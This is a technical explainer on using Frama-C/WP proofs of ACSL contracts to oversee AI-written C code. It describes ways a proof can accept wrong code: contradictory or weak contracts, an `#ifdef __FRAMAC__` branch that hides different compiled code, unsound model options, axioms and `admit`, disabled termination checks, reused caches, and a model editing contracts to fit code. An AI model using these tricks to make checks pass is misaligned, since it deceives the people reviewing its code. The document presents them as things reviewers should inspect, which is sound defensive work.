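# Machine-checked ACSL contracts as evidence about AI-written C code, and how to tell when a proved contract is vacuous or too weak

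## What an ACSL contract says, and why a proof of it might help oversee AI-written code

The ANSI/ISO C Specification Language (ACSL) is a notation for specifying what a C function should do, precisely enough that a tool can try to prove that it does. Annotations go in C comments that begin with `/*@`, so an ordinary compiler ignores them. The main tool that reads them is Frama-C, an open-source platform for analysing C programs developed by the French research institutes CEA-List and Inria. Its WP plug-in turns the annotated code into logical formulas, called proof obligations, and passes them to automatic theorem provers. If the provers prove every obligation, the code meets its annotations for all inputs the annotations allow, whereas tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try.

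AI models now write C code faster than people can read it, and they can also write its ACSL annotations. An overseer, meaning whoever has to decide whether to run such code, could use a proof as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the annotations, because the proof shows only that the code satisfies them. In *From Natural Language to Verified C*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a model write C functions and their ACSL annotations, and WP proved 298 of the results. A check of the annotations against the original requests then rejected 51 of the 298.

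### The clauses

A function contract is the set of ACSL clauses attached to a C function. It divides the duties between the function and its callers. Baudin, Cuoq and colleagues (2026), in *ANSI/ISO C Specification Language*, the reference manual, define the clauses that matter most here, three for the function and two for the loops inside it:

- `requires P` gives the precondition. The caller must make sure that P holds at the moment of the call, and the function may rely on it.
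- `ensures Q` gives the postcondition, which must hold when the function returns.
- `assigns L` is the frame clause. L lists the memory locations that the function may change. Every other location must hold the same value at the end as at the start.
- `loop invariant I` goes in front of a loop. I must hold when execution first reaches the loop, and each pass through the loop must preserve it.
- `loop variant V` goes in the same place. The integer V must be nonnegative at the start of each pass and smaller at the end of it, so the loop cannot go round forever.

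If the author leaves out `requires` or `ensures`, the default is `\true`, a condition that always holds.

Take a function `max_of(a, n)` that should return the largest element of an array `a` of `n` integers. With its full contract and loop annotations it looks like this:

```c
/*@ requires n > 0;
    requires \valid_read(a + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns  \nothing;
    ensures  \forall integer i; 0 <= i < n ==> a[i] <= \result;
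    ensures  \exists integer i; 0 <= i < n && a[i] == \result;
*/
int max_of(int *a, int n)
{
  int m = a[0];
  /*@ loop invariant 1 <= i <= n;
      loop invariant \forall integer k; 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m;
      loop invariant \exists integer k; 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m;
      loop assigns i, m;
      loop variant n - i;
  */
  for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    if (a[i] > m) m = a[i];
  return m;
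}
```

The array must have at least one element, and all `n` elements must be readable. Under the frame clause, the function changes nothing that its caller can see. No element exceeds the returned value, `\result`, which is itself an element (`==>` means "implies"). Prevosto's *ACSL Mini-Tutorial* gives almost the same contract for a function called `max_seq` and explains why the frame clause is needed. Without it, a function body could overwrite every element with zero, return zero, and satisfy both `ensures` clauses.

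The annotations in front of the loop are for the provers, not the caller. The provers cannot step through a loop with an unknown number of passes, so they reason about one arbitrary pass instead. When the loop ends, `i` equals `n`, so the two quantified invariants become the two postconditions.

An invariant can be true and still carry too little information for that one-pass argument. Baudin and colleagues give the example of a loop in which `x` counts up from 0 while `y` counts down from 10, stopping when `y` reaches 0. `x` never reaches 11, but `0 <= x < 11` still fails as an invariant, because a pass that started with `x` at 10 and `y` at 3 would end with `x` at 11, and the invariant doesn't rule out that start. Adding `x + y == 10` fixes this. So WP can fail to prove correct code because an invariant is missing. Wang and colleagues show this with a function that searches an array for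 the first occurrence of a value, where WP proved 21 of 22 obligations because one invariant was missing.

### Why an emptier contract is never harder to prove

These clauses are based on the Hoare triple, which Hoare introduced in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). The triple is now usually written {P} C {Q}, and it means that if P holds before the code C starts, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. For `max_of`, P is the two `requires` clauses joined by "and". Q is the two `ensures` clauses plus the frame clause, since ACSL treats the frame as a relation between memory before and after the call.

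Because of the words "and C finishes", code that loops forever satisfies every triple. Prevosto explains that by default ACSL also requires a function to terminate whenever its precondition holds, and that the loop variant lets a prover establish this.

Hoare also gave the rule on which most of the trouble with contracts rests, the rule of consequence. Written as one rule, it is:

> If {P} C {Q} holds, and P′ implies P, and Q implies Q′, then {P′} C {Q′} holds.

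P′ is stronger than P (fewer states satisfy it), and Q′ is weaker than Q (more states satisfy it). The rule is right because any state satisfying P′ also satisfies P, so the original triple applies to any run of C that starts in such a state. If the run finishes, its final state satisfies Q and therefore also Q′.

The rule implies that every program that meets the contract (P, Q) also meets (P′, Q′). Strengthening the precondition or weakening the postcondition can therefore allow more programs to meet the contract, but it never excludes one that already did. If P′ is "false" or Q′ is "true", every program meets the contract. An author who cares only about acceptance loses nothing by weakening the contract in these ways, and gains if the code is wrong, or correct but hard to prove.

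The rule is about what is provable, so a real prover with a time limit could in principle fail to prove a weaker condition that is written awkwardly. Usually, though, weakening a condition makes the proof easier. Deleting an `ensures` clause, for example, removes the obligation to prove it. Loop invariants do not follow the rule, because the provers both prove them and rely on them, so weakening one can break a proof that used to work.

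A stronger precondition gives every caller more to prove, and a weaker postcondition gives it less to rely on. In a fully verified program, a vacuous or weak contract on an inner function therefore tends to cause a proof to fail elsewhere. Neither the outermost function nor a single function that a model writes on request has a verified caller, so their contracts don't get this check.

A specification can be too weak without anyone intending it. Hoare's first worked example was a program that divides x by y by repeated subtraction, giving a quotient q and a remainder r. He proved that when it finishes, x = r + y × q and r is less than y, and he remarked that this was a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition for correctness. The condition doesn't require the program to finish, and it never does when y is 0. The condition also doesn't stop a program from changing x and y, as a frame clause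 would, so a program that sets x, q and r to 0 and y to 1 satisfies it without dividing anything.

### Three degraded contracts for `max_of`

Suppose the author adds one line to the preconditions and leaves everything else alone:

```c
requires n > 0;
requires \valid_read(a + (0 .. n-1));
requires n <= 0;
```

No `n` meets all three, so no call satisfies the precondition, and the triple holds for any body, including `return 42` or one that overwrites the array. The `ensures` clauses are still complete and correct, which will reassure a reader who skims the contract for them. A contract like this is vacuous, meaning that any code satisfies it. Few people would write a contradiction this obvious, but one can also arise across a dozen clauses and a couple of helper definitions, where it is much harder to see. Smoke tests are meant to catch such contradictions by trying to prove "false" from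 the assumptions. A contract is also vacuous if its postcondition always holds, which is the other extreme of the rule of consequence.

For the next version, restore the preconditions and delete the last `ensures` clause, the one that makes the result an element of the array:

```c
/*@ requires n > 0;
    requires \valid_read(a + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns  \nothing;
    ensures  \forall integer i; 0 <= i < n ==> a[i] <= \result;
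*/
```

The body `return INT_MAX;` now passes, since no `int` is larger than `INT_MAX`. This contract is weak, not vacuous. It still excludes some wrong programs, such as one that always returns the first element, and what it guarantees is true and relevant, but it doesn't guarantee that the result is the maximum. Weak contracts are probably the hardest of the three to notice, because every clause in them would also appear in a correct contract.

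The last version keeps only clauses about range and frame:

```c
/*@ requires n > 0;
    requires \valid_read(a + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns  \nothing;
    ensures  INT_MIN <= \result <= INT_MAX;
*/
```

Every `int` satisfies the `ensures` clause. Wang and colleagues call a contract shell-only when it has only safety, frame, null-pointer, range or shape clauses and no clause about the task itself. This contract would fit any function that takes a nonempty array and returns an integer without side effects, whether that integer is the minimum, the sum modulo some number, or a constant. It is not quite vacuous, because the frame clause still rules out code that alters the array. Without the frame clause, the contract would place no condition on the result or on memory.

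The table shows how a verifier should judge four bodies under each contract.

| Body of `max_of` | Full contract | "Is an element" dropped | Range and frame only | Contradictory precondition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the loop shown above | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| `return INT_MAX;` | rejected | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| `return a[0];` | rejected | rejected | accepted | accepted |
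| `a[0] = 0; return 0;` | rejected | rejected | rejected | accepted |

The correct loop passes in every column, as the rule of consequence requires. An overseer who sees only "accepted" next to that loop can't tell which column's contract it was checked against, and the contracts differ greatly in which wrong programs they would also accept. An acceptance is valuable to the extent that the contract would have rejected wrong programs.

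Wang and Sun's check rejected 51 proved functions. Of these, 17 had shell-only contracts, and the rest had contracts that contradicted the request or were too unclear to match with it. The check is lenient, though, because a contract needs only one clause that ties an output to a condition on the input. The contract that admits `return INT_MAX` would therefore pass as what Wang and Sun call a "slice" of the requirement.

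Not every weak contract is defective. Prevosto writes that partial specifications, supplemented by informal descriptions, are the kind people are most likely to meet in practice. How much a contract should cover depends on its purpose. A shell-only contract can support a useful proof that the code never reads outside its array, if the verifier is set to check for that. Prevosto also points out that ACSL itself offers no way to find out whether a contract captures everything its author wanted. Someone has to reason about the application to determine that.

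### Proofs from an author nobody trusts

Acceptance is still worth relying on because it does not depend on trusting whoever wrote the code. Finding a proof may take ingenuity or thousands of failed attempts, but checking one is mechanical. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it therefore does not matter if language models hallucinate, since a small proof checker will reject any invalid proof and make them try again. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), a Stanford essay on formal methods as a form of oversight, argues that as arguments from AI models outgrow what experts can follow, formal proof reduces the human job to checking that the formal statement is the one people meant. With Frama-C, the checker is not so small, because the overseer has to trust WP and the provers behind it, which are sizeable programs. But the overseer can rerun them without trusting the model.

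The arrangement dates back to 1996, when *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) described a way for an operating-system kernel to run machine code from applications it had no reason to trust. The kernel defines and publishes a safety policy. An application supplies its code with a formal proof that the code obeys the policy, and the kernel checks the proof before running the code.

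In Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the policy consists of rules about which operations are allowed and an interface made up of preconditions and postconditions. The producer and the receiver each use the code and the policy to compute a formula that, if true, guarantees the code complies. The producer proves the formula, and the receiver only has to check the proof. The receiver needs to trust only the policy and the simple program that checks the proof. If someone tampers with the code or the proof in transit and the check still succeeds, the tampering does no harm because the resulting code still obeys the policy.

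The receiver sets the policy here, and one of Necula's own examples shows how much this matters. The example is a hand-optimised assembly routine that adds up the integers in a list, for use by ML programs. Its precondition was that a certain register holds a list of the right type, and its postcondition was that the register holds an integer. A routine that returned 0 for every list would have passed. This shell-only contract misled nobody, because the receiver wanted foreign code that respected memory and types and had asked for exactly that.

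AI-written C usually lacks both advantages. The overseer wants the code to return the largest element, not just some integer, and the model that wrote the code has often written the contract too. Necula's guarantee against tampering covers the code and the proof, but it gives no protection if the untrusted party can edit the policy.

This matters more as proofs get easier to produce. In May 2026 they were still hard to produce. *VeriContest* (2026) found that GPT-5.5, given correct code and a correct specification for competitive-programming problems, produced an accepted proof for only 13.82% of them, although up to ten rounds of repair raised its rate from 14.5% to 48.5%. By September *SWE-Proof* (2026), which used the verifiers Nagini, Velvet and Lean and did not cover C, found that the specification was the bottleneck. Coding agents resolved 85.0% of real software issues unaided and between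 94.0% and 96.2% when given a correct specification, but specifications they wrote themselves did not help. In November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified a proof of 17 million lines that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had released the day before. Alpöge found it with the AI model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which came from the communities' own library, and two independent tools confirmed, without people reading the 17 million lines, that the proof proved that statement.

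## How Frama-C reaches the verdict "proved", and what the verdict assumes

Frama-C has to translate a C program into logic before it can prove anything about it, whereas Lean's checkers work directly on the mathematical statement that people want proved. The translation adds assumptions that don't show up in the final count of proved goals. According to the *WP Plug-in Manual* (Baudin, Bobot and colleagues, 2026), Frama-C's WP plug-in turns the annotated code into a graph, computes proof obligations from the graph, and runs provers on them. The option names and defaults below are those of Frama-C 33.0, released in July 2026.

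### From source file to graph

Before WP starts, Frama-C runs a preprocessor over the source (gcc's, by default), parses and type-checks the code together with its annotations, and rewrites the code into a simpler form of C with the same meaning. Correnson, Cuoq and colleagues (2026), in *Frama-C User Manual*, describe the choices it makes on the way. It uses its own versions of the standard C headers instead of the machine's, and it assumes a 64-bit x86 processor unless the option `-machdep` names another target. It also defines a macro, `__FRAMAC__`, which lets source code detect that Frama-C is reading it. The macro has honest uses, but an untrusted author could fill the body of `max_of` like this:

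```c
#ifdef __FRAMAC__
  /* the correct loop */
#else
  return INT_MAX;
#endif
```

WP would prove the loop, but an ordinary compiler, which doesn't define the macro, would build the other branch. Any macro defined only on Frama-C's command line can have the same effect. The option `-print` shows the code that Frama-C analysed, so a reviewer can compare it with the code the compiler gets.

WP then builds a control-flow graph for each function. The nodes are points in the program, and each edge carries a single assignment, call, test with its outcome, or return. Every annotation becomes a condition to prove at some point, a condition to assume at some point, or both. When WP verifies `max_of`, it assumes the precondition at the entry and has to prove the postconditions at the return. When it verifies a function that calls `max_of`, it has to prove the precondition before the call and may assume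 the postconditions after it. Inside a function body, `assert p` makes WP prove p and then assume it, `check p` makes it prove p without assuming it, and `admit p` lets it assume p without proof.

### Working backwards from the goal

WP is short for "weakest precondition". The weakest precondition of some code for a goal Q is the least demanding condition before the code runs that guarantees Q afterwards. For an assignment, WP finds it by substitution. For example, if `x > 0` must hold after `x = x + 1`, then `x + 1 > 0` must hold before it. To prove that a function f meets a contract (P, Q), WP computes the weakest precondition W of the whole body for Q and passes the provers the claim that P implies W. If they prove it, {P} f {Q} follows by the rule of consequence.

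Blanchard, Correnson and colleagues, in *No Smoke without Fire*, write down the step that WP repeats. Suppose instruction k leads from point a to point b, and φ is a goal that remains at b. Let s be the state of memory at a, and s′ the state at b. The goal that remains at a is then:

> assumes(a) holds in s ⇒ k leads from s to s′ ⇒ φ

In words, if everything assumed at a is true and the instruction has its usual effect, then the rest of the goal follows. WP applies this rule along every edge until it reaches the function's entry.

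The start of `max_of` makes a short example. When execution reaches the loop, the second invariant has to hold, so the goal there is "every `a[k]` with 0 ≤ k < i is at most m". Two assignments come before it, `m = a[0]` and `i = 1`. Stepping back over both of them and adding the precondition gives:

> n > 0 ⇒ m = a[0] ⇒ i = 1 ⇒ (for every k, 0 ≤ k < i ⇒ a[k] ≤ m)

(The precondition about readable memory also belongs on the left, but this goal doesn't need it.) After substitution, k can only be 0, so the goal reduces to a[0] ≤ a[0].

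Every obligation has this form, with the assumptions from the whole path on the left and one goal on the right. If the assumptions contradict each other, the implication is true for any goal, which is why `max_of` with a contradictory precondition passes with any body. Most of the problems described below come from unchecked assumptions on the left.

An `if` splits the path in two. Where the branches meet, WP gives a variable a new name and records what it equals on each side, because copying the remaining goal into both branches could double the formula's size at each `if`. In `max_of`, the value of `m` after the `if`, written m′, equals `a[i]` when `a[i] > m` and the old value m otherwise. WP can then state the remaining goal once, in terms of m′.

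### The obligations for `max_of`

When the backward walk meets a loop, WP cuts the loop at its invariants. Write I(i, m) for the three invariants of `max_of` together: i lies between 1 and n, none of the first i elements exceeds m, and m is one of them. Write Q(m) for the two postconditions with m as the result. The proof then comes down to these implications:

```
entry          n > 0                  ==>  I(1, a[0])
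preservation   I(i, m)  and  i < n    ==>  I(i + 1, m')
exit           I(i, m)  and  i >= n   ==>  Q(m)
```

WP splits them further. It issues two obligations for each invariant (entry and preservation) and one for each `ensures` clause, which makes eight here. The loop variant adds two more, and the frame clauses and termination add a few others.

All of this is easy to prove by hand. At entry, the range invariant holds because n > 0, and the other two hold because a[0] is at most a[0] and equal to it. For preservation, if i and m satisfy I and i < n, then the new index i + 1 is at most n. The `if` makes m′ at least as large as both m and a[i], so the first i + 1 elements are all at most m′. One of them equals m′, because m′ is either a[i] or m, and m occurs among the first i elements. At exit, i ≥ n and i ≤ n give i = n, which turns the second and third invariants into the postconditions.

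For the preservation step, WP drops every fact at the top of the loop about the variables in the `loop assigns` clause, here `i` and `m`, except what the invariants state. It keeps the facts about everything else, so the array still has the contents it had at the call.

When the array is [5, 3, 7] and a pass starts with i = 2, the invariants imply that m is at least 5 and at least 3, and equal to one of them, so m is 5. Since a[2] is 7, the `if` sets m′ to 7, and i becomes 3. The obligation holds because 1 ≤ 3 ≤ 3, the values 5, 3 and 7 are all at most 7, and 7 is one of them. The provers must prove this for every array and every i at once.

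If the third invariant is deleted, i = 3 and m = 100 satisfy the other two on the same array, since no element exceeds 100. At the exit, WP would have to prove that 100 is an element of the array. It isn't, so the proof fails, even though no run of the code ever puts 100 in `m`.

### What the solvers answer

WP first passes each obligation to Qed, its built-in simplifier. Qed evaluates constants, substitutes equal terms, and removes unreachable branches, which reduces some obligations to "true". In an example from Baudin and colleagues, Qed proves one of the two postconditions of a function that swaps two integers and leaves the other to a solver. WP sends the remaining obligations to external provers through Why3, a platform that connects many of them. By default, WP uses only Alt-Ergo, with a limit of 2 seconds and 1,000 megabytes per obligation. The option `-wp-prover` adds others, such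 as Z3 or CVC5.

These provers are SMT solvers (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories"). Such a solver looks for values that make a formula true. WP wants to know whether an obligation φ holds for all values, so it sends the negation of φ, and the solver in effect searches for a counterexample. Blanchard and colleagues set out the possible answers:

- UNSAT: no values make the negation true. There is no counterexample, and WP marks the obligation as proved.
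- SAT: some values make the negation true, so φ fails for those values.
- UNKNOWN: the solver could not decide, or it ran out of time or memory.

Only UNSAT counts towards acceptance. UNKNOWN is no evidence of a bug, since the same obligation might be proved with a timeout of 10 seconds instead of 2, or by a different solver. SAT does not establish a bug either, because a solver could return the state with m = 100 for the correct `max_of` with an invariant missing. With the option `-wp-counter-examples`, which is off by default, WP requests such values from solvers that support it. They are useful for debugging, though Baudin and colleagues warn in the WP manual that the reported conditions may not be sufficient to make the obligation false. A reviewer who gets a counterexample should run the function on its inputs and check whether the result breaks the contract.

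WP also fails to prove some correct code because it checks a stricter condition than the contract states. Suppose a version of `max_of` overwrites `a[0]` with a marker and restores it before returning. This version satisfies `assigns \nothing`, which only requires memory to be the same before and after the call. But WP proves an `assigns` clause by checking that the clause lists every location the code writes, and `a[0]` is not listed, so the proof fails.

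An unproved obligation therefore gives the reviewer little new evidence, while a proved one gives much stronger evidence, provided that the solver's UNSAT answer was correct. With `-wp-run-all-provers`, WP sends each obligation that Qed didn't finish to every listed solver, even after one succeeds, so one solver can confirm another's result.

### What a proof takes from other functions

WP proves one function at a time. When it meets a call, it looks at the contract of the function and not at the body. Consider a caller that contains these lines:

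```c
int a[3] = {5, 3, 7};
int r = max_of(a, 3);
//@ check r == 7;
```

At the call, WP has to prove that 3 > 0 and that the three elements are readable. It may then assume the postconditions, which are that `r` is at least as large as each of 5, 3 and 7 and equals one of them, so `r` must be 7. Without the clause requiring the result to be an element, WP could conclude only that `r` is at least 7 and could not prove the `check`, even though every run of the correct loop returns 7.

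This keeps large proofs manageable, because someone can rewrite the body of `max_of` and prove it again without touching its callers. But a caller's proof succeeds whether or not anyone has proved `max_of`. When WP proves a property that relies on another, it records the dependency, and Frama-C counts the property as fully valid only once the other has been settled. Correnson and colleagues call these records a guide for engineers, neither correct nor complete, and advise against relying on them for a formal assessment.

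WP normally checks a precondition only where other code calls the function, so a function without callers gets no such check, as Blanchard and colleagues point out. If the program has a main entry point (the function `main`, unless `-main` names another), WP also tries to prove that function's precondition, with the global variables at their initial values. The option `-lib-entry` turns this off.

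When a model delivers a function without any callers, the reviewer can supply the missing check by writing a few callers like the one above, one for each intended use. If the model has added `requires n <= 2`, Frama-C will fail to prove that precondition at the call with three elements.

### Assumptions that nobody proves

The contracts of functions whose code is missing are the easiest assumptions to overlook. WP has no body to check, so it assumes the postcondition holds. In an example from Blanchard and colleagues, `main` sets `x` to 0, calls an external function `incr(&x)` and returns `x`. The postcondition of `incr` is that it adds 1 to the variable, but its contract also includes the frame clause `assigns \nothing`, which means that the variable is unchanged. After the call, WP's assumptions contradict each other, which lets it prove that `main` returns 42.

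If the external function has no contract, Frama-C generates the missing clauses. It derives the frame clause from the parameter types, and Correnson and colleagues warn that this can be wrong because it doesn't account for functions that modify global variables. For example, if a logging function receives an error code and increments a global counter, the generated clause would leave out the counter, and WP could then "prove" that a caller never changes it. Frama-C ships with contracts for many C standard library functions, but Correnson and colleagues count these among the things a user has to trust, and say that the user must ultimately proofread them.

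An `axiom` is a logical statement that WP uses without proof, whereas a `lemma` produces a proof obligation. One false axiom can make every obligation in the file provable, and an `admit` clause can do the same from the point where it appears. Blanchard and colleagues report that smoke tests exposed soundness bugs even in WP itself, especially in its standard logic library, which contained many axioms. The developers have since turned most of those axioms into lemmas or proved them in Coq, a proof assistant.

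The most far-reaching assumption is probably that the program has no run-time errors, such as reading outside an array or overflowing an integer. By default, WP generates no obligations about this. In the swap example from Baudin and colleagues' manual, the first contract doesn't require the two pointers to be valid, yet WP proves all 4 goals and gives only the warning "Missing RTE guards" (RTE means "run-time error"). Adding that requirement and a frame clause, and switching on `-wp-rte`, raises the count to 10, and 4 of the new goals are about memory accesses. If the body of `max_of` began with `int t = a[n];`, which reads one place past the end of the array, and never used `t`, it should still pass a default run under the full contract but fail with `-wp-rte`.

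C also leaves the result of signed integer overflow undefined, but WP by default treats signed addition and negation as exact, assuming that overflow has been ruled out separately. Correnson and colleagues use a function that returns the absolute value of an `int` by negating negative inputs. With the postcondition `\result >= 0`, it would pass a default run, although negating the smallest `int` overflows. Here too, `-wp-rte` adds the missing obligation. Unsigned addition needs no such check for the proof to be correct, because WP models it as wrapping around, as C does. Even with `-wp-rte`, coverage isn't complete. In the swap example, it warns that it skipped the checks for unaligned pointers and invalid function pointers.

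The options that select a model of arithmetic and memory can do more harm. The selector `real` replaces floating-point numbers with exact real numbers, which Baudin and colleagues call "completely unsound". They also say that automatic provers have little success with the correct floating-point model, so an author whose proof is stuck has a reason to switch to `real`. `cast`, which allows unlimited conversions between pointer types, is also unsound.

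Even the default memory model adds assumptions. It assumes that pointers cannot reach a variable whose address the code never takes. For example, when WP analyses a function that sets `*p` to 0 on its own, it can prove a contract stating that the global variable `total` stays the same, because it assumes that `p` does not point to `total`. A caller elsewhere that passes `&total` breaks this assumption. WP prints these separation conditions with its results but checks them only under an experimental option, `-wp-check-memory-model`.

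Since version 29, Frama-C has by default required every function to terminate unless its contract allows otherwise, and WP requires either a variant for each loop or a proof that execution never reaches the loop. Blanchard and colleagues show what can happen without this requirement, using a function whose postcondition is that the result is 0. The function contains the loop `while (x > 0) ;`, which never ends if `x` starts above 0, followed by `return 42`. With the termination requirement switched off, WP proves everything, including the postcondition. Execution gets past the loop only if `x` is not positive, and with the precondition and the loop invariant `x >= 0`, that should leave only `x = 0`. This does not make 42 equal to 0, so the proof also needs an entry condition that makes the `return` unreachable.

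The printed example therefore probably contains a mistake. When called with 0, the function skips the loop and returns 42, which violates the postcondition, so a sound verifier should reject it. If the test is changed to `x >= 0`, the example works as intended. The loop never ends, so execution never reaches the `return` and any postcondition passes. The same happens if the body of `max_of` is `while (1) ;`. An author can cause this with the option `-generated-spec-custom terminates:skip` or by writing `terminates \false` in the contract.

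Time limits are different, because a timeout can leave a true obligation unproved but can't make a false one pass. They matter when someone repeats the run, since a proof that took 1.9 seconds on the author's machine may time out on a slower one. The option `-wp-steps` instead limits the number of prover steps, which doesn't depend on the machine's speed.

| What acceptance relies on | Default in Frama-C 33.0 | How to inspect it |
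|---|---|---|
| Contracts of functions without bodies | WP assumes them; Frama-C generates missing frame clauses | List every function that the code calls but does not define, and read its contract. With `-generated-spec-mode safe`, a missing frame clause means "may change anything" |
| Axioms and `admit` clauses | WP assumes them | Search the source and all headers for `axiom`, `admit` and `import` |
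| Precondition of a function with no caller | Unchecked | Write callers for the intended uses |
| No run-time errors | WP assumes this | Rerun with `-wp-rte` and read the remaining warnings |
| Memory and arithmetic model | `Typed+var+int+float` | Look for `-wp-model` on the command line, and read the separation conditions WP prints |
| Termination | WP tries to prove it | Look for `terminates` clauses and for `-generated-spec-custom` |
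| Time limit | 2 seconds per obligation | Rerun with a longer limit, or with `-wp-steps` |

### Records to demand with a claim of "proved"

A reviewer should ask for enough to repeat the run, and then repeat it on a machine the author doesn't control. For `max_of`, a reasonable command would be:

```
frama-c -wp -wp-rte -wp-smoke-tests -wp-prover alt-ergo,z3 \
        -wp-cache none -wp-report-json wp.json max_of.c \
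        -then -report -report-untried
```

The records to keep are these:

- The complete source, including headers, with the author's exact command line. A line such as `Proved goals: 12 / 12` counts only the goals that the run selected. The option `-wp-fct` restricts a run to certain functions, `-wp-prop="-@assigns"` leaves out every frame clause, and WP never tries to prove a clause that carries the label `no_wp`.
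- The versions of Frama-C and of each solver. WP has had soundness bugs, and because of some of them its developers withdrew support for contracts on single statements, and for loops built with `goto`, in version 23.
- Fresh results. WP can reuse earlier answers from a cache, and in its `offline` mode it never runs a prover at all. An author who supplies the cache also supplies the verdicts, so the command above turns it off.
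- The whole console log, with its warnings about run-time errors, generated contracts and separation conditions.
- The JSON report, which has one entry for each goal, with the function, the source line, the verdict and the prover. The reviewer should find an entry for every `ensures` and `assigns` clause in the contract. For smoke tests the field to read is `passed`, because there a verdict of "valid" is bad news.
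- The property report that `-report` prints. With `-report-untried` it includes the properties that no tool has tried to prove. Frama-C gives the status "considered valid" to a property that it has no way of proving, such as the postcondition of an external function, and a property can reach the highest status, "surely valid", while depending on one of these. Correnson and colleagues add that as long as any property in the program is still unknown or untried, none of the other statuses is certain, "surely valid" included.

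## Choosing who writes the contract, and from what

WP treats a contract the same way whoever wrote it, but an overseer should consider who wrote it and from what. A contract that a user wrote before any code existed records what the user wanted, while one that a model derived from finished code may record only what the code does. Published systems follow one of three arrangements, and even a clean, repeatable acceptance means something different in each.

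| Arrangement | What acceptance shows | What someone still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes the contract, a model writes the code | The code does what the person wrote down | Whether the person wrote down everything they wanted |
| A model writes the contract from the requirement | The code fits the model's reading of the requirement | Whether that reading is right |
| A model writes the contract from the code | The contract describes the code correctly | Whether anyone wanted code like that |

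Suppose the body of `max_of` contains `a[i] < m` where it should have `a[i] > m`, so that it returns the smallest element. The proof fails if the user wrote the full contract, or if a model correctly translated the sentence "return the largest element" into a contract. But a model that wrote the contract from the code could correctly describe a minimum, and WP would then prove that the code meets the contract.

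### A person writes the contract

This is Necula's arrangement with a language model as the untrusted producer. *VeCoGen* (Sevenhuijsen, Etemadi and Nyberg, 2024) describes a tool that takes an ACSL contract, an English description and some unit tests, and asks a model for ten candidate functions. The tool compiles each candidate and runs WP on it, with checks for run-time errors. If none passes, it picks one of the candidates that did best on the unit tests, returns it to the model with the compiler and verifier messages, and asks for ten more. It repeats this at most ten times.

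Sevenhuijsen and colleagues tried the tool on 15 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. With GPT-3.5-turbo it solved 9 problems in the first batch and 13 in the end. With GPT-4o it solved 14, and with Llama-3.1-70B all 15. The problems were easy for a verifier because the researchers left out any whose known solution used a loop, so nobody had to find loop invariants. They also left out problems that an expert could not specify within three hours.

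The contract did little to help the model write the code. The tool solved 8 problems with only the contract in the prompt, 13 with only the English description, and 13 with both. The contract was useful for rejecting wrong candidates, which is also what an overseer needs it for.

Sevenhuijsen and colleagues proved that a known correct solution met each of their contracts, and a second expert read each contract for completeness. By the rule of consequence, a solution that meets a contract also meets any weaker version of it, so the proofs could expose contracts that demanded too much, but only the second expert could catch those that demanded too little.

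Experts do make such mistakes. To explain how ACSL works, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues use a function that adds two positive integers and stores the sum in `*result`. The English description allows inputs from 1 to 1,000,000, but the precondition allows only 0 to 1,000. This body would therefore pass:

```c
*result = (x <= 1000 && y <= 1000) ? x + y : 0;
```

It returns 0 for nearly every pair of inputs that the description allows. Yet according to the paper, any program verified against this contract is guaranteed to implement the intended behaviour.

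The model might also edit the contract, so an overseer should keep a separate copy of the contract and any helper definitions it uses, and compare them with the versions in the file that WP checked.

Few human-written contracts are available for testing such systems on a larger scale. To build *CASP*, Hertzberg, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues (2025) searched 25.7 million public C files and found 2,958 with ACSL annotations. Of these, 1,180 needed only the standard C libraries, and WP proved 292 of those without changes. For each of the other 888, they sent the file and its unproved obligations to Gemini 2.0 Flash and asked for a repair, up to seven times. WP proved 177 of the repaired files. They extracted 506 functions with proved contracts from the resulting 469 files and inspected each function and its contract by hand. CASP is the largest open collection of its kind, and researchers can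 use it to test models that write code from contracts or contracts from code.

When a CASP file failed verification, Gemini was prompted to "repair the ACSL specifications so that they pass Frama-C's verification", to leave the C code alone unless a change was absolutely necessary, and not to alter the code's purpose. Many of the repairs were probably harmless, such as correcting the order of clauses or adding a loop invariant. But if a file failed because a correct contract exposed a bug in the code, these instructions steered Gemini towards changing the contract. More than a third of the source files went through this process. If a test gives a model a CASP contract and has it write the code, the contract may therefore look like a target set by a person, although another model may already have adjusted it to fit existing code.

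### A model writes the contract from the requirement

Most people who ask for a C function can't write ACSL, so one option is to have a model translate their request. *NL2ACSL* (Su, Wu and Zhao, 2026) does this with several model-based agents. One agent infers from the description what the function should do. The system then looks up matching grammar patterns and logic templates in an ACSL knowledge base, and another agent uses them to write candidate contracts. A final agent, trained by reinforcement learning, picks the candidate that best keeps the meaning of the description while following ACSL's syntax. Verification succeeded for 74.4% of the contracts with GPT-4o and 69.5% with DeepSeek-V3.

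Those percentages do not show how many contracts matched their descriptions. If one model writes the code and another writes the contract, both working only from the request, the contract doesn't inherit mistakes from the code. A bug then gets through only if the contract happens to allow it.

This can still happen, most easily where the request has a gap. For example, "Return the largest element" does not specify what to do with an empty array. One model may write code that reads `a[0]` without checking the length, and the other may write `requires n > 0`. WP accepts the pair, but the user may have empty arrays. Using the same model to write both the code and the contract probably makes shared misreadings more likely. VeriGen-C, built by Wang, Sun and colleagues, deliberately gives up part of the separation by writing the contract from both the request and the code to make the proof easier.

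The overseer's remaining task is to compare the contract with the request. For `max_of`, that means checking five clauses against the one-sentence request, without reading the loop.

### A model writes the contract from the code

Often only the code is available. Tools that infer specifications from code existed long before language models. Daikon, for example, runs a program many times and reports conditions that held in every run, though they may fail on other inputs. AutoSpec, which Wen and colleagues published in 2024, applies language models to this problem for C programs. It builds a graph of the program's functions and loops, asks a model for candidate annotations, and refines them with feedback from the verifier.

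*AutoACSL* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, June 2026) gives the model more information about the code. On the 57 programs for which AutoSpec's developers had published detailed results, the paper's tool fully verified 45 and AutoSpec 37, both using GPT-3.5-turbo.

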